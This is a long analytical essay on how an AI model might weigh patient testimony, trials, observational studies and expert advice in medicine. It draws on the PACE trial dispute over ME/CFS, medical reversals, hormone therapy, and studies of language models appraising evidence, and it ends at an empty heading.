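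An assistant can still use the idea to check whether it would doubt the same report from someone of another sex or with a less disputed diagnosis.

### The PACE trial

The dispute over exercise as a treatment for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) shows how much can depend on such judgements. The illness causes disabling fatigue, often with pain, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, and nobody knows its cause. A characteristic symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even trivial effort makes people worse, typically hours or days later, and recovery is slow.

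In graded exercise therapy, patients increase their activity in planned steps. The theory is that they stay ill because inactivity has made them less fit, and that they can reverse this. Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), a talking treatment, addresses the fear of activity that supposedly keeps them inactive. In 2007 NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, recommended both. Patients' organisations reported that both could do harm. *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* reports that surveys by the charity Action for ME had suggested that pacing, or staying within one's available energy, helped most.

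The PACE trial compared all three treatments, and Action for ME helped to design its version of pacing. In *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy*, White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 641 patients at six British clinics to specialist medical care, either alone or with up to 15 sessions of pacing, CBT or graded exercise. Patients knew which treatment they had, and they rated their own fatigue (0 to 33, lower is better) and physical function (0 to 100, higher is better).

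After a year, fatigue was 3.2 points lower with graded exercise than with specialist care alone (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.8), and function was 9.4 points higher (4.4 to 14.4). With CBT, fatigue was 3.4 points lower and function 7.1 points higher. Pacing made no clear difference to either score. Between 1% and 2% of patients in each group had a serious reaction to treatment. White and colleagues concluded that CBT and graded exercise were safe and moderately effective.

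### The recovery thresholds

Two years later, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported that 22% of patients had recovered with either CBT or graded exercise, compared with 7% on specialist care alone. To count as recovered, patients had to score in a "normal range" for fatigue and function, rate their overall health as much better, and no longer meet the trial's definition of the illness.

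But the investigators had relaxed several thresholds since publishing their plan in 2007. The plan required a function score of at least 85, and the paper required only 60. Patients had entered the trial with scores of up to 65, so someone could decline from 65 to 60 and still pass that part of the test. The investigators explained that about half of working-age adults would miss a threshold of 85. They arrived at 60 by taking the average score in an English population sample, 84, and subtracting one standard deviation (a measure of spread), 24.

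Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, obtained data from the trial under freedom-of-information law. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018), which Matthees co-authored, applied the original definitions to the data. It also objected that the population sample included chronically ill and very old people, whereas the median score among healthy adults under 60 is 100.

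| Share of patients after one year | Specialist care alone | With CBT | With graded exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 45% | 59% | 61% |
| Improved, original definition | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Recovered, published definition | 7% | 22% | 22% |
| Recovered, original definition | 3% | 7% | 4% |

On the original definition, the differences in recovery weren't statistically significant. Whether the differences in improvement were significant depends on how many comparisons one corrects for. Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, so researchers lower the usual cut-off for significance, a p-value of 0.05. Wilshire and colleagues divided it by the six comparisons in the original plan, which gave 0.008, and neither CBT (0.015) nor graded exercise (0.010) met that cut-off. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for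 chronic fatigue syndrome*, defended the trial they had helped to run and called this correction excessive. They would have corrected for two comparisons, which gives a cut-off of 0.025 that both treatments meet.

Sharpe and colleagues added that the trial's oversight committees had approved the new scoring of the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data. Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence of such approval for the new definition of recovery. In their rejoinder, *Response*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) wrote that they regard a trial's protocol as a contract, but that the PACE team treated it as a preliminary plan.

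After this exchange, the claim that a fifth of patients recovered is no longer credible. The result on improvement is stronger, because even under the stricter definition, about one extra patient in ten reported feeling substantially better.

It is less clear whether they were better. Wilshire and colleagues cite an analysis of trials in other illnesses, where patients who knew which treatment they were getting overstated their improvement by 0.56 standard deviations on average. White and colleagues had equated half a standard deviation with 2 points of fatigue and 8 of function, so a bias of 0.56 standard deviations would be about 2.2 and 9 points. That is roughly two-thirds of the benefit on fatigue and nearly all of it on function. The comparison is crude, but results were also disappointing on measures that expectations influence less. Patients who did graded exercise walked somewhat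 further in six minutes, but the groups didn't differ in fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims.

Sharpe and colleagues reply, with good reason, that the pacing group controlled for expectations. Its patients received as much attention as the others and started out more confident in their treatment than the CBT patients, yet they improved less. Wilshire and colleagues answer that the CBT and exercise manuals told patients how effective those treatments were, while pacing patients received no such message.

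### Two groups of patients

The participants' ratings were testimony too, so the dispute is partly between patients. In 2011 Tom Kindlon, of the Irish ME/CFS Association, combined eight patient surveys and found that 51% of 4,338 respondents said graded exercise had made them worse. In PACE, physical function worsened in 11% of patients who did graded exercise, 18% of those who had specialist care alone and 25% of those who tried pacing, according to *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*.

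All of these figures can be accurate. People hurt by a treatment have more reason to answer a survey about it. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that some clinics outside the trial may have increased patients' activity too fast. PACE also selected patients by the Oxford criteria, which don't require post-exertional malaise, so it may have included people for whom exercise is safer. But White and colleagues found similar results in the 329 participants who met a definition of ME that requires fatigue after exertion. Critics reply in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* that the trial defined malaise too loosely, as "feeling ill after exertion".

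The 18% of patients who got worse without any of the three therapies show why it is hard to tell what caused a decline. If they had been exercising, they might reasonably have blamed the exercise.

### NICE changes its advice

NICE reviewed the question again for its October 2021 guideline. Its *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) covers 12 randomised trials of graded exercise in adults, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low or very low certainty. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated themselves, many results came from single small trials, and most trials left it unclear whether nearly all participants had post-exertional malaise. Compared with usual care, graded exercise reduced fatigue at 12 weeks but made no important difference at 134 weeks.

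NICE also appraised interviews and written survey answers. Some patients had stopped exercising because of severe relapses, and others had persisted and become worse in the longer term. The raters lowered their confidence in this finding from moderate to low after checking how many of the patients clearly had post-exertional malaise. These ratings concern how well a finding represents patients' experiences, so even a high one wouldn't show that exercise caused the relapses.

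In the new guideline, NICE told clinicians not to offer "any programme that uses fixed incremental increases in physical activity or exercise", as quoted in Action for ME's *Hot topics*. It kept CBT only as support for people living with the illness. Jonathan Edwards, an expert witness, had gone further in NICE's *The difficulties of conducting intervention trials for the treatment of myalgic encephalomyelitis* (2021). He argued that nobody could interpret trials with these flaws and that it was inappropriate to recommend either therapy.

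Many specialists objected. The Independent's *Graded exercise therapy 'should no longer be recommended for people with ME'* reported that NICE had planned to publish in August but paused after complaints. Three clinicians resigned from the guideline committee, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*. Several royal colleges, the professional bodies for British doctors, protested that a fixed schedule didn't describe the personalised programmes clinics were using. Peter White, who had led PACE, complained in Disability Talk's *Chronic fatigue guidelines scrap ME exercise therapy advice* (2021) that NICE had banned a treatment a Cochrane review supported, while recommending energy management on little evidence.

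White had a point about the double standard. NICE's raters also judged most of the evidence on self-management as low or very low certainty, and most of it showed no benefit. Specialists can also point to a series of randomised trials that found benefits, and to the low rate of decline among PACE patients who exercised. But patients described a specific harm, and it fits the symptom that distinguishes their illness. The trials that seemed to contradict them relied on self-ratings from people who may not all have had that symptom.

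NICE had good grounds to stop recommending graded exercise routinely, because the benefit was modest and uncertain and the possible harm was serious. Its wording, "Do not offer", is harder to justify under GRADE, which normally allows only conditional advice when certainty is low. Defenders can reply that a patient who misses a modest benefit loses less than one who becomes bedbound. Patients' testimony supports that judgement about risk, but it doesn't show how often exercise does such harm.

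### The Cochrane review in 2026

The review White cited, *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2019), still stands. It concluded that exercise "probably has a positive effect on fatigue" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Chronic fatigue syndrome*). "Probably" is GRADE's term for moderate certainty. NICE's raters had excluded an earlier version because it pooled different kinds of exercise and different comparison groups. The review covers only studies found by May 2014.

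Cochrane promised an update in 2019 and abandoned it in December 2024. Cochrane's *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* gives the reasons as too little new research and too few resources. According to the blog Absolutely Maybe, advisers to the update had listed more than 100 unaddressed criticisms. Tuller (2025), a co-author of the PACE reanalysis, argued that the promise had never depended on new research and asked Cochrane to withdraw the review or mark it as out of date. Cochrane has done neither, though an editorial note, last amended in March 2025, gives the date of the searches.

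In *The efficacy of exercise in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, Zhao, Gou and Zhang (2026) pooled 17 trials with 1,944 participants and again found that exercise improved fatigue. But patients always know whether they are exercising, so the pooled estimate has the same weakness as PACE's.

### When patients praise a treatment that doesn't work

Patients' testimony can also make a treatment seem better than it is. Pacing might be an example, since patients recommended it but adding it to specialist care brought no extra benefit in the PACE trial. However, NICE's committee suspected that the trial's version of pacing had encouraged patients to do more, and noted that specialist care already included advice to avoid extremes of activity.

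In 1998 doctors reported that three autistic children had improved after receiving secretin, a digestive hormone, and many parents sought it for their own children. Adrian Sandler and colleagues (1999) gave 60 children a single dose of either secretin or a placebo without telling the parents which. Children in both groups improved, and secretin worked no better than the placebo. After learning this, 69% of the parents were still interested in the treatment. They had seen their children improve but were wrong about the cause. An assistant with a policy of believing testimony about effects would have recommended secretin.

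### Reports an assistant can't check

Suppose a user tells an assistant that graded exercise left them bedbound. The assistant can't examine them, read their records or confirm that they were ever ill. It can still accept their account as true for the conversation, because doubting it would rarely help them and could do harm. It should leave the cause open and ask how soon the decline followed the exercise and whether anything else had changed. It should also explain that patients with ME/CFS often report getting worse after graded exercise, and that trials haven't ruled out the exercise as the cause. If the user is still exercising and getting worse, the assistant has enough reason to suggest that they stop increasing their activity and talk to a clinician.

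An assistant should require stronger evidence when being wrong would do more harm. Accepting that someone is exhausted does little harm if they are mistaken. But one unverified report is not enough evidence for telling other people that a treatment is dangerous, or for helping the user obtain a risky drug because they say it worked before.

Thousands of reports online don't solve the problem, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 10,000 people try a treatment and 500 get worse. If half of those 500 post about it and only one in twenty of the others do, 250 of the 725 posts, or 34%, will describe harm, even though only 5% of the people who tried the treatment got worse. The posts would look the same if the illness had made those 500 people worse and the treatment had done nothing. Testimony about gender treatment has the same problem.

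Many posts also give opinions without describing any experience of treatment. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a 2025 analysis of tweets about ME/CFS, includes complaints about PACE's definition of the illness and its neglect of patients' views. Such complaints may be correct, but they aren't reports of harm, and some may be copied. Similar wording doesn't reliably show copying, because people with chronic illnesses now use AI to help tell their stories, as *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026) describes.

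Online reports are most useful for finding harms that researchers should measure. An assistant can give them more weight when people describe the same unusual sequence of events, wrote before the suspected harm became widely known, or had expected the treatment to help. It should tell the user that a harm is commonly reported, but should not estimate the risk from the number of posts.

### How models treat patients' accounts

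Models may also absorb the prejudice that Kidd and Carel describe. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested this by giving language models neutral and stigmatising versions of clinical notes, and concluded that stigmatising language skews their decisions. One pair of notes described a man with possible fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that routine tests don't detect. In the stigmatising version, the doctor puts the word "disease" in quotation marks, calls the man "noncompliant" for not taking a drug that he says doesn't work, and writes that he "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search.

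That experiment tested how models respond to a doctor's description of a patient, not how they weigh a patient's own report against a trial or whether they treat people with ME/CFS differently. To find out, auditors could give an assistant the same account of getting worse after exercise and change only the diagnosis, from ME/CFS to multiple sclerosis. They could also reverse the outcome, as with the paired questions about weak studies, to see whether the assistant questions a reported improvement as readily as a decline.

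## How often trials, observational studies and expert advice have been right

Each of the four policies depends partly on a prediction about which source will turn out to be right when sources conflict. Researchers have studied how such conflicts ended over decades of medicine. Their studies cover trials, observational studies and expert advice, but not patients' testimony.

### Established practices that failed a trial

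*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 7,036 articles, most of them from 2003 to 2017, in three leading journals. Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice; 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. In 396 trials, an established practice did no better than an older or lesser alternative, which the researchers call a medical reversal. They report this as 13% of all the trials, but the share of trials of established practices, 24%, is more useful because a trial can't reverse a practice that nobody has adopted yet.

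Some of the reversals are clear. Stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5% of the wearers and 1% of the others.

Other entries are weaker. In one trial, women offered yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 had 0.83 times the risk of dying of breast cancer of women who had usual care (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.04). The catalogue lists this as a reversal, but the interval runs from a third fewer deaths to slightly more, so the result is a lack of firm evidence of benefit. Experts had also not agreed on every practice in the list. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline endorsed it or if they could show that anyone used it outside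 a trial. They include vitamin A for newborns in poor countries, for which the World Health Organization had already said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation.

The trials could be wrong, so the researchers looked for a systematic review of each practice. They started with 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 because a review contradicted the trial. Reviews confirmed 209 of the rest and were inconclusive on 109, and 78 practices had no review. Reviews that reached a clear conclusion therefore agreed with the trial about 11 times out of 12. This is good support for trials, but it isn't independent, because some reviews included the trial they were used to check.

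A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. For 41 of the 64, nobody had pooled trials of the practice to confirm the result.

### Why this isn't an error rate for experts

Established practice may be wrong less than a quarter of the time, because researchers choose which practices to test and have little reason to spend millions on one that nobody doubts. Journals also choose which trials to publish, and may prefer surprising ones.

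Suppose a field has 1,000 established practices, and researchers test 200 of them and find that 48, or 24%, fail. These results alone don't establish the field's overall error rate, which also depends on the 800 untested practices. If those are all sound, the overall rate is about 5%. If they would fail as often as the tested ones, it is 24%. They might be even worse, because nobody has checked them, and if half would fail, the overall rate is about 45%.

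It also doesn't show how often the other established practices worked, because the remaining 1,248 trials include the 19 that reviews contradicted and many with inconclusive results, as well as those in which the practice worked. But hundreds of practices in use failed when tested, so an assistant has no basis for treating a practice as almost certainly effective just because doctors use it.

### Expert advice that lagged behind the trials

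Expert advice can also be wrong because it lags behind the evidence. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) studied this lag for heart attack treatments in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*. For each treatment, they combined the trials one at a time, in date order, to find when the pooled result first showed that the treatment worked. They then compared those dates with 30 years of advice in review articles and textbook chapters.

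Drugs that dissolve blood clots save lives after a heart attack. More than half the experts didn't recommend them, even for particular cases, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown the benefit, according to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). Seven years after the trials had established that the drugs reduced deaths by about 20%, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. Most experts recommended routine use of drugs that stop clots forming, such as aspirin, only after a delay of 10 years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did nothing or might do harm, including drugs of the type tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

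The longer delays are a little unfair to the experts, who would have had to pool the trials themselves, using methods few doctors knew. Retesting the combined result after every new trial also raises the chance of a false positive, so the earliest date at which a benefit looked proven may be too early. A fairer measure starts with the publication of a pooled analysis that experts could have read. By that measure, most experts took six years to recommend routine use of the anti-clotting drugs, which is still a long time for patients to go without an effective drug.

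The study covers one disease in a period before most systematic reviews existed, so a 13-year delay may not be typical today. But many of the experts had never put the trials together, let alone weighed them and found fault. Antman and colleagues concluded that finding and analysing trials had become too specialised for experts to do without better databases and statistical methods. An assistant therefore has less reason to presume that specialists have already considered a contrary trial, but it can check whether the guideline's references include it.

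### Do observational studies give the same answers as trials?

The 1979 ranking put observational studies below trials, and GRADE still starts them two levels lower. This difference in rank would matter little if the two designs nearly always produced similar results. Four recent studies have compared their results on the same questions.

For each question, the researchers divide the estimate from trials by the estimate from observational studies. If the risk with a treatment is 0.80 times the risk without it in observational studies, and 0.86 times in trials, the ratio is about 1.08. A ratio of 1 means the two estimates are the same. When a treatment is beneficial, a ratio above 1 means that trials found a smaller benefit than observational studies did.

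The broadest study is the Cochrane review *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), which combined 34 earlier comparisons from across medicine. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) covered 346 questions about drugs.

In two papers, a German group compared nutrition trials with cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies in nutrition* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) compared pooled trials with pooled cohort studies. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) matched single trials with single cohort studies.

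| Study | Average ratio, trials to observational studies (95% interval) | Likely range for a new comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toews, all health care | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) | 0.81 to 1.44 | 10 of 28 pairs probably pointed in opposite directions |
| Salcher-Konrad, drugs | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.12) | Not given | 54 of 346 pairs differed by more than chance |
| Stadelmaier 2024, nutrition | 1.04 (0.99 to 1.10) | 0.77 to 1.41 | 64 of 79 pairs failed a strict test of agreement |
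| Stadelmaier 2025, nutrition | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 0.64 to 1.56 | 9 of 54 pairs differed by more than chance |

(Salcher-Konrad and colleagues divided the other way and reported 0.95. The table inverts their figure to match the rest, and their studies without random assignment include some experiments.)

On average, observational studies give about the same results as trials, and people who want regulators to rely on them more can cite these figures. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If observational studies report twice the actual benefit for one treatment and half for another, the average ratio is still 1, even though patients would be misinformed about both treatments.

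The third column shows how much this matters. Suppose observational studies find that a treatment cuts a risk by 20%. Based on the range from Toews and colleagues, trials of the same treatment might find anything from a 35% cut to a 15% increase. Toews and colleagues rated their finding as low certainty, partly because the comparisons varied so much and only 11 of the 47 reviews they collected had a low risk of bias.

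Salcher-Konrad and colleagues provide the best comparison of trials and observational studies on individual questions. In 35% of questions, one design's estimate was at least twice as favourable as the other's, and the trial's was the more favourable in almost half of those cases. The two designs led to different statistical conclusions about a drug's benefit in 38% of questions. In most of these cases, one design had found a benefit and the other was inconclusive, often perhaps because it had too few patients. One design showed a benefit and the other a harm in only 4 of the 346 questions. The sample may make observational studies look more reliable than they are, since it includes only questions on which reviewers had thought the two designs similar enough to pool.

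In nutrition, the 2024 study found that when cohort studies suggested a diet or supplement was beneficial, trials found a smaller benefit, with an average ratio of 1.10. When cohort studies suggested harm or no effect, the ratio was 0.88, so trials may have found less harm, although the interval just included 1. These differences partly cancel out in the overall average of 1.04. Some of this pattern would arise by chance, because sorting studies by their results groups together those that happened to err in the same direction. Confounding would produce the same pattern by making foods look better or worse than they are.

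The two nutrition studies do little to settle the dispute over the NutriRECS advice on meat, because most of their pairs concerned vitamins, minerals and other nutrients, which are easy to put in a pill and test. Only 6 of the 64 pairs in the 2025 study concerned foods.

All four studies measure how often the designs' results differ, but they can't show which result was right. If a trial's patients differ from the user in relevant ways, its result can be less accurate for that user than one from a careful cohort study of similar patients. Stadelmaier and colleagues found the clearest disagreement when trials tested supplements and cohort studies measured the nutrient in people's blood, so the two designs were effectively addressing different questions.

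### Hormone therapy and the heart

Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. Doctors also began prescribing it to prevent disease, and by the 1990s it was among the most commonly prescribed medicines. Much observational evidence supported its preventive use. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that across more than 40 studies, women who had used hormones had a 40–50% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who never had.

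The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial that began in 1993, tested this by assigning women aged 50 to 79 to hormones or a placebo. In 2002 the investigators stopped the part of the trial that combined oestrogen with a progestin, after an average of 5.2 years. Coronary heart disease was 29% more common with the combined hormones than with the placebo (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%), and stroke was 41% more common, according to *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*. The part that tested oestrogen alone, in women without a womb, ran until 2004 and found no significant increase in heart disease, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*.

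One explanation for the conflict is confounding, and the lower rate of homicide among hormone users is good evidence that they differed from other women. The other is timing. Most women in the observational studies had started hormones around menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average. For combined hormones, the risk of heart disease was 0.89 times that on placebo among women within 10 years of menopause, 1.22 times after 10 to 19 years, and 1.71 times after 20 years or more. For oestrogen alone, the risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease was 0.63 times that on placebo among women in their fifties and 1.11 times among those in their seventies.

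Researchers often try to rescue a favoured treatment after a disappointing trial by dividing the participants into subgroups. The timing explanation is more credible than most such attempts because researchers had already proposed it in the 1990s, after experiments on monkeys. Oestrogen reduced coronary artery disease by 50–70% if treatment began when the monkeys' ovaries were removed, but had no effect if it began the equivalent of many human years later.

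Later trials have not settled whether hormone therapy protects against heart disease when started near menopause. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that KEEPS, a trial in newly menopausal women, found no significant difference in calcium deposits or artery wall thickness after four years. The women were healthy and developed so little disease that the trial was unlikely to detect protection. *Menopausal hormone therapy and women’s health* cites four pooled analyses in which hormones reduced heart disease in women who were under 60 or within 10 years of menopause. Those analyses grouped whole trials by their participants' average age or time since menopause, so other differences between the trials could account for some of the effect.

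For years the US labels for these products carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. In July 2025, experts at an FDA panel called for changes, according to Healio's *FDA approves revised hormone therapy black box warning for menopause treatments* (2026). In November the agency announced that it would remove those risks from the box, as Axios' *FDA scraps "black box" warning from menopause hormone therapy* (2025) reported. It approved new labels for the first six products in February 2026. The FDA said women in randomised studies who started treatment within 10 years of menopause had fewer fractures and fewer deaths from any cause.

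The change is narrower than some headlines implied. The agency kept the boxed warning that oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency also advised keeping warnings about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere on the label. It recommended starting treatment for moderate to severe symptoms before 60 or within 10 years of menopause, which is different from recommending hormones to healthy women to protect their hearts. The Medical Letter, a bulletin that reviews drugs, wrote that long-term safety data in younger women "would be welcome".

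The trial correctly showed that combined hormones don't protect the heart when women start them in their sixties, and the doctors who had prescribed them for that purpose were wrong. The observational studies may have been partly right about younger women. The advice of the 1990s and the blanket warning both applied results to women unlike those studied. If an assistant had told a 51-year-old with severe hot flushes only that a randomised trial found harm, it would have given her a result from women twelve years older.

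### How often the evidence is firm

Reversals and hormone therapy are unusual cases because researchers ran large trials. To see how often the evidence is that good, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews*, took a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and 2021. Links Medicus' *We don't know whether most medical treatments work* (2022) reports that, of 1,567 interventions, only 5.6% had high-quality evidence of a statistically significant benefit on the review's main outcome.

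There was even less evidence on harm. According to the abstract of Howick and colleagues' paper, reviews had measured harms for only 577 of the interventions and found statistically significant harm from 127. The abstract reports this as 8.1% of all the interventions, but it is 22% of those whose harms were measured.

The words "not effective" in the paper's full title could lead readers to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no benefit. Most of the other 94% of treatments have not been shown to fail. The figure also doesn't represent the care patients receive, because reviewers tend to choose questions that are in doubt, and a treatment doctors use a million times a year counts the same as one they hardly use. The researchers also relied on the reviewers' own GRADE ratings, which vary between teams.

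Applying the ranking with a less demanding standard produces more answers. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined the conclusions of 852 reviews from 2010 and early 2011. In 48.5% of them, the reviewers judged at least one intervention effective, and in 16.3% they advised against using one. But in 58.0% they found too little evidence to support or reject an intervention. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many reviews covered several interventions.

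### What this implies for a default rule

No study has collected cases where trials conflicted with expert consensus and counted how often each was right. The reversals catalogue comes closest, and it favours trials. When a large trial measures an outcome that matters to patients and contradicts an established practice, an assistant should normally lead with the trial. Before doing so, it should check that the trial's confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit, that the participants resembled the user, and that no later review contradicts the result. Trials of mammography from age 40 would fail the first check, and trials of hormone therapy would fail the second for a woman of 51.

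When only observational studies exist, the assistant should report their estimate rather than dismiss it, but should use the word "may" because trials could easily find something different. Under GRADE, evidence from such studies starts at low certainty. This looks reasonable for a single question, even though the studies' average error across many questions is close to zero.

For many of the questions that reviewers take up, an assistant following the evidence hierarchy could say nothing firmer than "may" or "very uncertain". A developer who makes the hierarchy the default therefore needs a second rule for those questions, and the obvious candidate is to follow expert recommendations. The record gives no reason to think experts are usually wrong where trials are missing, but it can't show that they are usually right either, because nobody has tested the practices they recommend in those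 cases.

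## Whether AI models can judge the strength of evidence

An assistant has to tell a strong trial from a weak one before it can lead with the first or write "may" about the second. Sometimes it can look up a human team's published rating. If nobody has rated the evidence, or a new trial has appeared since the rating, it has to appraise the studies itself, and any rule that depends on those appraisals is only as reliable as they are. Researchers have tested language models on several parts of this job, mostly with models smaller or older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

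### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Annotators turned the reviewers' conclusions into 284 questions about how an outcome with one treatment compared with the same outcome with another. For each question, models received the studies behind the conclusion, in full where the text was freely available and otherwise as abstracts, and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

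The 24 models ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, but size made little difference beyond that. Training models to reason at length before answering had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, R1, but a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning beat the ordinary version.

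Extra training on medical text never improved a model's score and usually lowered it. Several of the medical models often failed to give their answers in the required format, and one always did, so their scores partly measure how well they follow instructions.

All the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose it, and often chose "no difference" instead, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no benefit. They also agreed with the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lack scepticism toward weak studies. The researchers tried to correct this with a prompt telling the model to note each study's design and participants and grade it using a table of evidence levels much like the old pyramid. The pattern remained, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%. Developers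 therefore can't rely on an evidence pyramid in an assistant's instructions to produce good appraisals.

The models probably overestimate the strength of evidence, but the test exaggerates the problem. When reviewers reported no significant difference, the annotators made "no difference" the correct answer, however wide the confidence interval. A model that answered "uncertain effect" because the interval was wide would have been marked wrong, even though GRADE recommends that reasoning. The models also had only abstracts for 215 of the 329 articles, and abstracts often omit the flaws that lead reviewers to distrust a trial.

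DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% where none did, which suggests that it went along with whatever the individual studies reported. But this result is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues had used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. If the model misread the only study on a question, that question went into the "none agreed" group, and the model would probably misread the study again during the test.

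MedEvidence also gave "reduces" and "may reduce" the same label, so a model could get full marks without judging how certain any of the findings were.

### Evidence grades inside the model

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether the strength of the evidence for a claim can be predicted from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple formula, called a linear readout, to predict a property of the text from these numbers. Earlier work had found that readouts can sometimes tell true statements from false ones even when the model's own answers don't.

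The study collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low. It used 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received only the claim, without the research behind it. Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on some of the claims and tested it on 3,093 others. Separately, he asked each model to state the grade in words.

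The study measured the readouts' success with a score called AUROC. For the grade "low", this is the chance that a readout ranks a randomly chosen claim graded "low" as more likely to be "low" than a randomly chosen claim with any other grade. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect readout gives 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the readouts had a median AUROC of 71.8%.

The models' stated grades were much worse. They were correct about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four grades at random, and their correlation with the actual grades was close to zero. Showing the models eight graded examples first didn't help. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable grades.

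These results suggest that the models register how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. Further checks make that explanation doubtful.

| What the prediction used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50% |
| The model's activations | 71.8% |
| Word and letter patterns in the claim, with no language model | 78.9% |
| Activations, tested on unfamiliar topics | 58.0% |
| Activations, tested on an unfamiliar grading system | 52.0% |

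(The figures for activations are medians across the 22 models.)

A program that only counted words and letter patterns predicted the grades better than a readout of the models' activations did. Combining the two didn't beat the program alone in any of the 22 models. The readout had mostly learned which vocabulary goes with which grade, and often which source a claim came from. Nearly all the "very low" claims came from one database of trial reports, while most "high" claims came from a catalogue of medical reversals or from a US panel on community health programmes. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance. The readout worked best on the smallest model and worst on models trained to reason, which would be odd if it measured an understanding of evidence.

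If a model's stated grades are guesses, a developer who tells it to follow the evidence ranking will get confident labels, such as "moderate certainty", that have no basis. The developer could read grades from the model's activations instead, but this readout depends so heavily on wording that rephrasing a claim could change its grade, and it fails on grading systems it wasn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the readout to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check, but acknowledges that a simple word counter does this about as well.

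The study is weaker evidence about whether models can appraise research. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from an automated database, and no expert had graded them. A program had scored each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh labelled the best-scoring group "moderate", the middle group "low" and the worst "very low". An expert couldn't have recovered those labels from one sentence about a trial's result either, because the sentence wouldn't reveal how the researchers had run the trial.

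25% is also too low a baseline for the accuracy figures, because almost half the test claims (48.5%) had the grade "low". A program that always answered "low" would have beaten both the models' stated grades and the typical readout, which was right 47% of the time. Users shouldn't trust a grade that one of these models gives to a bare claim. These results don't show how well a model would grade a study it had read, and the paper didn't test closed models, including the leading commercial ones.

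### When the supplied trials are absurd

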